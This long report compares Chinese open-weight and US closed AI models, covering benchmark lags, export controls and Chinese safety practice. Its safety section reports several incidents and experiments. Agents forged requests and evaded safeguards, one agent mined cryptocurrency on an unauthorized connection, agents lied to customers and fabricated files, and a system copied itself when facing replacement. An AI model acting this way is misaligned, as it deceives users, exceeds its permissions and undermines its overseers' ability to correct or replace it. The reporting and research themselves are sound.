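Tveit Ihle measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined score. He sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those thresholds counts as a lag of 4.3 months. He collected about 110 such measurements from nine public and eight private benchmarks. By the spring of 2026, the lag on the private benchmarks was almost twice as long as on the public ones.

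Tuning for the public tests is the obvious explanation, but Tveit Ihle lists several problems that could exaggerate the difference:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a faulty installation can make a model slightly worse.
- OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and closed developers may have seen parts of the ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them to their servers.
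- All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so some of the difference could come from the subject instead of the secrecy.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid the first problem because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private PortBench, it scored 42%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. Zhipu had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. These results support Tveit Ihle's finding, although the benchmarks also differ in the task they set, since PortBench requires rewriting a whole program and SWE-Bench Verified requires fixing a single bug.

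Tveit Ihle suspects that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers tend to train on tasks that a computer can score, and even private benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. He calls this speculation, and there is some evidence against it: GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' new office-work exam.

Another private test is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR doesn't seem to have published a result for any Chinese model from 2026. According to a reader's comment below Tveit Ihle's post, the last result was for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025. It was 58 minutes, about the same as for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. A comment is a weak source, but that lag is within the range for private tests.

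### Hacking is a separate measurement

Security testers have produced many of the most careful estimates, but they cover only hacking. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in that attack than the published range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released.

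A study that estimates time horizons for hacking gives a similar figure. It puts Zhipu's GLM-5, from February, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to 4o4 AI's copy of Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 452*.

Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's index for hacking, though Tom's Hardware described it in late November as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence. A model's lag in hacking can be shorter or longer than its general lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in front-end coding.

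How far GLM-5.3 lags in hacking is disputed. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend. A lag of six to seven months would mean that GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

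Anthropic's own researchers found the two models much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so these results would put the lag at about four months.

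But that is only one benchmark, while Epoch AI's index uses about fifteen. On another test, which Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in only 4 of 100 tasks, though GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all of them. Anthropic has a reason to stress GLM-5.3's ability, because it argues that the model's lack of effective safeguards makes it dangerous, but it has no commercial reason to exaggerate a competitor's ability. Barry's figure is probably the better estimate of the lag in hacking as a whole, and Anthropic's results show that the lag may be shorter in the most dangerous part of hacking.

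### Why percentages mislead

Some of the most quoted figures give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites the index as evidence that Chinese models have caught up rapidly.

The 2.7% is a difference of 39 points on a rating like the ones chess players have, where the best models score somewhere around 1,450. The zero of such a scale is arbitrary, because only differences between ratings affect the predictions. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model, the same gap would be 1.6%. If they subtracted 1,000, it would be more than 8%. What the 39 points do determine is how often the leader wins:

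$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}}\approx 0.56$$

So people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56% of comparisons. That advantage is small, but "2.7%" doesn't describe it, and we can't work out from either figure how many months it took to build.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3% has a different problem. A score of zero is meaningful on LiveBench, the test behind the figure, but the percentage gap depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. Mint reported in October that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on the test and Anthropic's best model 83.4, so DeepSeek's score was 3% lower. But if the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, DeepSeek's model made 14% more mistakes, with 18.9 per hundred questions against 16.6.

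The percentage gap also depends on how hard the test is. When every good model scores above 80, none can be far behind in percentage terms. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, which is much harder, the updated V4.1-Flash scored 26 points below the leader's 58, a gap of 45%. That doesn't mean DeepSeek was 45% behind either.

Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% early in the year and at 9% in May. The fall suggests that DeepSeek has really improved, but not that it has covered four-fifths of the distance. For comparison, Hindustan Times reported in a June article that Claude Fable 5 was about 17% cleverer than GLM-5.2 and that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

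### Models waiting for release

Public tests measure the time between releases, but a developer may finish a model some time before releasing it. Lambert estimated in Interconnects in August that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the main reason Chinese developers stay so close to the public frontier, since they keep improving their models while the American companies are still testing theirs. He thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better internal models than Zhipu and Moonshot do.

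If $L$ is the lag between public releases, and $h_{US}$ and $h_{CN}$ are the times for which each side holds its models back, the lag between finished models is

$$L+h_{US}-h_{CN}$$

If the public lag is four months, the American delay two months and the Chinese delay one week, the resulting lag is almost six months. These delays are only illustrative, because Lambert's "days" and "months" are an informed observer's judgement and no developer publishes when it finishes its models. Zhipu also took longer than a few days with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners first and planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement.

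CAISI's July results include one restricted American model, Mythos Preview, and so provide a rare comparison between a restricted model and the best public one, GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Mythos Preview was 2 points ahead on PortBench and 5 points behind on CAISI's other set of hacking challenges. These results cover one model at one time, so they are weak evidence about models that Anthropic or OpenAI never show to outsiders.

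American delays can also make the gap appear to shrink even when Chinese models haven't improved any faster. This happened in June, when GLM-5.2 came out while Fable 5 was switched off.

Chinese developers also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. ByteDance, for example, was reportedly pre-training a far larger model in August. But if Lambert is roughly right about release times, the real lag is at least a month longer than the lag between public models.

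### Did the gap narrow and then widen?

The gap was, if anything, growing until the spring of 2026. Tveit Ihle finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four.

It then narrowed in the summer, and the best evidence comes from organisations that measured it more than once:

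- UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell to four to seven months, from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.
- CAISI's general estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, though it reached the first figure with trend lines and the second by finding the most similar American model.
- On the ECI, the best Chinese model was between 7.5 and 10.7 points behind in late April and 5.2 points behind on 1 September. At the yearly trend, that is a fall from somewhere between six and nine months to about four and a half.

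All three results could be partly luck, because each depends on a few releases. But they come from different tests, and both governments have reasons to be cautious about saying that China is catching up. The gap probably did narrow, by roughly two months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. At the start of each era, a leading developer finds a new method and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues calculate that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

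This is compatible with Tveit Ihle's growing gap because the two measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match a fixed target, the model that opened the era, while Tveit Ihle measures the distance to a frontier that keeps moving. A developer can match the first reasoning model quickly and still fall behind its successors. The halving is also weak evidence of a trend, since three eras give only two comparisons, and it is easier to identify where an era began after it is over.

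By November the gap in scores had widened again. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader. By late November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind on the same version.

The change is much smaller when measured in months. On Artificial Analysis' long-run index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December, a lag no longer than those of the summer. The 18 points can't be converted into months yet because too few older American models have scores on version 5.

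Tom's Hardware warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, up from the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated in September. That forecast assumes that American restrictions on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers further, and no test has measured a lag that long for the newest models. The score gap has been wider for five weeks, which is too short to establish a trend. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 fell 3 points further behind within three days in April, and Moonshot recovered by the summer. If the lag stays at about four months, a Chinese developer should match Fable 5.2 by around March 2027.

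## What chip export controls do to the gap

Whether a Chinese developer matches Claude Fable 5.2 by March 2027 depends partly on how many chips it can use before then. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but for most of that time Chinese companies could legally buy weaker Nvidia chips or rent the best ones in other countries. The US government didn't restrict large-scale renting until 19 November 2026, so no model released so far shows how the controls affect Chinese developers when such renting is restricted too.

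### From the first rule to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its first rule on AI chips, from 7 October 2022, covered both the chips and the equipment for making them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

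The 2022 rule applied to chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with chips with slower links, such as the H800, a version of the H100 that it sold in China for about seven months in 2023. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for *performance density*, roughly the computing performance per square millimetre of chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The new test ended sales of the H800. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

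BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Chips usually calculate twice as fast with numbers half as long, so TPP is about the same whichever length the manufacturer quotes.

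In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* again tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the new controls also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory next to the processor in a large AI chip. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added checks for factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

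The Biden administration's broadest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took full effect. It required licences worldwide and limited how many chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. At the same time, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US rules. Snyder (2025), in *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, reads this as a worldwide ban on using three Ascend models.

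Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits. The administration halted its sale in April of that year and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### How many H200s arrived

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20. In January 2026 BIS began considering export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the conditions included that sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers and that independent testers had to check the chips in the United States.

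The United States approved far more chips for Chinese companies than those companies received. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for them between December 2025 and May 2026. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

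By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so a chip can count as exported to China before any mainland company can use it.

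These figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000, that is 96,000 chips, about what the ten companies with US approval would have received at 10,000 each. Another 600,000 would have cost $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high. Mainland companies therefore probably received between a few tens of thousands and 100,000 H200s, at most about a ninth of the number Washington approved.

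Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments and did not explain why. The chips that arrived still matter, because 10,000 H200s could pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in one to two months.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Renting gave Chinese companies access to chips they couldn't buy, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Since October 2023 BIS had barred exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't specify whether this covered chips that a Malaysian data centre rented to a Chinese company. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

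Some Chinese companies bought chips, possibly hundreds of thousands, through foreign subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). BIS issued guidance at the end of May 2026 that such purchases needed a licence too.

The government acted on renting after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Khaleej Times reports that US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China.

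BIS posted the new rule on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, although the public can comment until January. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100s that is

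$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000}=750$$

Linked data centres that share work count together. At the speed assumed earlier for Kimi K3, 750 H100s would take between one and just over two years to pre-train it. They could do the arithmetic for the million practice attempts in the Zhipu example in about 30 hours. Under the rule, a Chinese company without a licence therefore cannot rent enough chips to train a large new base model, but it can rent enough for some post-training.

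Companies that already rented out larger amounts have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, unless the buyer is American. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. This exemption will be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent a lot of capacity abroad, both develop AI models and run shops and video apps.

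It is also unclear how firmly BIS will enforce the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former trade official, called this unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies on a large scale has been illegal since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice and gives data-centre owners an argument in court. However, Nvidia may make enforcement easier. On 30 November the company said it would apply the rule worldwide and require foreign firms that rent out its chips to use software that verifies their location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

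### How large the compute gap is

There seems to be no reliable count of each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Lin Junyang estimates that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much as China, which would give China between 1% and 9% of the two countries' combined total.

Spending suggests that the lower ratio is more accurate. In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend five to eight times as much as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, depending on the estimate for ByteDance. The difference in computing power is probably larger, because the American companies can buy better chips and have been spending heavily for longer.

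Nearly half of China's AI computing power comes from sources that the US government is now trying to cut off. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies rent 24% of their computing power abroad and get 22% from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If the US has ten times as much computing power as China today, its advantage would grow to about thirteenfold if China lost all the rented capacity ($10/0.76$), and to about eighteenfold if it lost the smuggled chips as well ($10/0.54$). These are upper limits on the immediate effect, since Chinese companies would replace some of what they lost.

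Huawei is China's most important domestic source of chips. James cites the only figure for its output, about 750,000 AI chips in 2026, from an unconfirmed leaked transcript of a DeepSeek meeting. Even if all those chips were as fast as the coming Ascend 950DT, they would equal about 375,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would provide 1.6 times as much computing power as Huawei's chips. Beijing may therefore be holding back more computing power at its border than Huawei can produce in a year.

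Huawei can't increase production just by building more factories, because Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. They can print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The December 2024 rule makes high-bandwidth memory another bottleneck, because a finished processor is useless without it. If Huawei can make a million processors but get memory for only 750,000, it can sell only 750,000.

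### Smuggling

Smuggling is the least certain part of these estimates, but court documents show how large a single case can be. In December 2025 a US export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment that Mint describes, the company showed the officer dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. It had allegedly bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. The case is ongoing.

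Only eight such officers worked worldwide in 2025, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. But the rule on renting may increase smuggling, because some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers might earn more by sending their chips to China than by looking for new customers.

Researchers found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns don't prove the chips were smuggled, since the developers may have rented them abroad.

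### One Huawei chip and many

Chip speeds can be compared fairly only for numbers of the same length, so the table gives speeds for 8-bit numbers. The B200's speed is calculated from the licence threshold, which equals about 330 B200s according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 300 | Exportable with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
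| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | Upcoming |
| Nvidia H200 | about 2,000 | Exportable with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and Beijing restricts imports |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | Barred from export to China |

Huawei's Ascend chip is half as fast as Nvidia's H100 generation, which dates from 2022. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, at 35,000 trillion operations per second in dense workloads, against 2,000 trillion for the Ascend with 4-bit numbers. If the Rubin figure is also for 4-bit numbers, as Nvidia's figures usually are, Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. It also has twice the memory and about five times the memory bandwidth.

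A developer can make up for weak chips by linking more of them. A cluster of $N$ chips with speed $P$ does $N\times P\times u$ useful operations per second, where $u$ is the share of its time that the average chip spends calculating instead of waiting for data. Suppose 10,000 B200s run at 40% and Huawei's chips, with less mature software, at 30%. To match the Nvidia cluster, Huawei needs

$$N=\frac{10{,}000\times4.5\times0.4}{1\times0.3}=60{,}000$$

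chips. That is 8% of its estimated output for 2026, so China could equip one or two leading developers this way. It could not do the same for all of them. The 160,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants for one data centre would take up more than a fifth of a year's production.

A larger cluster also breaks down more often. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every five hours and one of 60,000 every 50 minutes. After each failure, the training program must return to its last saved state. James reports that attempts to train on Ascend chips have failed, and Meituan's claim to have trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips is unconfirmed. Running a finished model is much easier, since a failure interrupts only the requests on the affected machines.

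### How a shortage of chips becomes a lag

A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, run less reinforcement learning and serve fewer customers. For the leaders, reinforcement learning has become the largest of these uses of compute. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. SemiAnalysis expected that share to reach 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%. A Chinese developer can therefore match a leader's pre-training and still fall behind because it lacks the chips to do as much reinforcement learning afterwards. Serving fewer customers also reduces its income, which leaves it less money to buy more chips.

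These effects take time because export rules stop new purchases but don't remove chips Chinese companies already have. If both countries started with the same number of chips and only the American stock doubled every year, the United States would have twice as many after one year and eight times as many after three. Developers then need months to turn extra chips into a better model.

A tenfold difference in compute has produced a lag of only a few months, probably mainly because leaders spend much of their compute finding out what works, and followers can skip most of the failed experiments. A follower loses that advantage once it tries to overtake, so a chip shortage should do more to keep China from leading than from following.

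### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that China's other advantages can't make up for its lack of chips. China trains many AI researchers, but many of them work in the United States, where they made up 35.7% of top researchers in 2025. At the end of that year, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Qian adds that the chip shortage makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to try new ideas there.

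China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of its electricity. The per-person figure doesn't matter here, because a data centre needs power at one site, however many people live in the country. Qian argues more convincingly that electricity is useful only to someone who has chips to run on it. Cheap power lets a Chinese company run 60,000 inefficient chips in place of 10,000 good ones, but the company still has to obtain the 60,000 chips first.

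Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Developers in both countries therefore pre-train on much the same data, mostly from the Western internet. Post-training needs specialised tasks and examples, and the Chinese industry that produces them is still young. That disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds, because Chinese developers can buy such data from American companies and generate more with their own models, although generating it also takes compute.

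### Zhipu's delay as a natural experiment

The new rule on renting comes closest to a natural experiment, because it suddenly cut the supply of chips for some developers. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. Some accounts, including one in Tom's Hardware, attribute the delay to reduced access to chips. But in the Reuters report behind them, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one unnamed person said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The rule on renting could delay it further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

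The rule is also unlikely to have caused the original delay, because it took effect on 19 November and existing suppliers have until February to get licences. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of Zhipu's current base model, which is enough to explain a late release.

Moonshot will be a better test because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3, according to KIberblick. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China couldn't replace the company's overseas capacity, and that losing all of it could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to twelve or more. In that case, Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

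If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, and each release still came equally close to the leader, its average lag would grow by three months, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. China's lag would grow by less if other Chinese developers released strong models in between.

A late Kimi K4 would not isolate the chip rule's effect, because distillation has become harder at the same time. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's are now so difficult to copy from. Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek would help separate the two causes, since better defences against distillation affect both companies, but DeepSeek has moved further towards Huawei's chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than DeepSeek in 2027, the loss of rented chips is the likelier reason.

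### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the United States is right not to sell chips to China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the controls on chipmaking equipment crucial to America's lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He wants Chinese companies to depend on American technology. Both executives have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the companies that would use the chips.

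The history of the gap offers little direct evidence that export controls maintain it. The gap was widest, at 14 months, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the first export controls, so the controls can't have created that lead. The gap then shrank while the controls got stricter.

That doesn't show that the controls failed, because each rule left a way around it. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally until the 2023 rule. Later models could use H20s, rented Blackwells or smuggled chips. The best evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese companies. Moonshot expects to slow down without foreign chips, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Both have some reason to overstate the harm, but it would be surprising if losing up to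 a quarter of the country's AI computing power had no effect.

Huang is partly right about efficiency. DeepSeek's work on compressing attention and Lin Junyang's account of designing around scarce chips fit his argument. But American developers also want to save computation, and they can apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips. Greater efficiency therefore helps China keep up but doesn't necessarily close the gap.

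Huang's argument about dependence fits recent events less well. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing restricted the imports, although Chinese companies were short of computing power. Huawei had also been selling Ascend chips for AI training since 2019, three years before the first rule. Huang could reply that Beijing learned not to rely on American suppliers because of the controls and reversals like the one over the H20. That is plausible, but if so, selling more chips now is unlikely to restore the dependence he wants. More sales would mainly give Chinese developers extra computing power while Huawei catches up. Four years after the first rule, Huawei's upcoming chip is only half as fast as the H100.

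## Safety practice and AI regulation in China

Chip controls may delay a Chinese model by some months, but they don't determine what its developer does if the model turns out to be dangerous. Chinese developers have noticed and stopped several faults without Western help. But they publish much less than the leading American companies about how they look for faults, and most of China's binding AI rules deal with other risks. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so they can't repair copies that have already been downloaded.

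### Faults that Chinese developers have found

In September 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its production training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. DeepSeek tightened its access controls in response, according to *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. The article also describes ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Its developers reported that it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without being instructed to, and had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected the activity and stopped it.

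No Western regulator or agreement played a part in either case. But the developers chose to report both, so the two cases are no guide to how many faults went unnoticed or unreported.

Chinese academics also test AI agents for deception. In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for simulated customer contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer required. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview or Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, compared with 84% for those running on a DeepSeek model. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly.

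The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Both Chinese and American agents guessed, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. At Fudan University in Shanghai, a system built on an older Qwen model came across information that it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to.

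These were controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures, but they do show that China has people who can recognise the kinds of behaviour that worry Western developers. As early as May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China*, by the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models. But university researchers mostly test models that are already public, so their warnings usually come after release.

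### What the developers publish

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows seven of the nine:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
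|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

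All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release. None had published a safety framework, a document that states which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. The reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving the most extreme risks to the government "complete passivity".

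The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests carefully but in private scores badly. Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Zhipu with having some means of responding to incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms.

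The index omits Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, half of the six Chinese companies that clearly train large base models. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and ByteDance formed a new safety team. Both steps are useful, but neither commits the company to withholding a model that fails a test.

Signed commitments have had little visible effect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The index, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no such framework from Zhipu. In December 2024 several Chinese developers signed domestic commitments that largely mirror the international ones, according to Longterm Wiki.

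American companies have also broken or weakened promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. A safety framework therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, but it lets outsiders notice when a company abandons its commitments.

Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of China's main AI conference. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving developers less computing power for tests. That is plausible for long agent evaluations, which use a lot of compute, but it doesn't explain the missing frameworks and whistleblower policies, which need hardly any.

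### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Zhipu's model card, this skill grew "faster than we expected" during post-training. Zhipu must have expected some improvement, because it had deliberately given the model hacking tasks to practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

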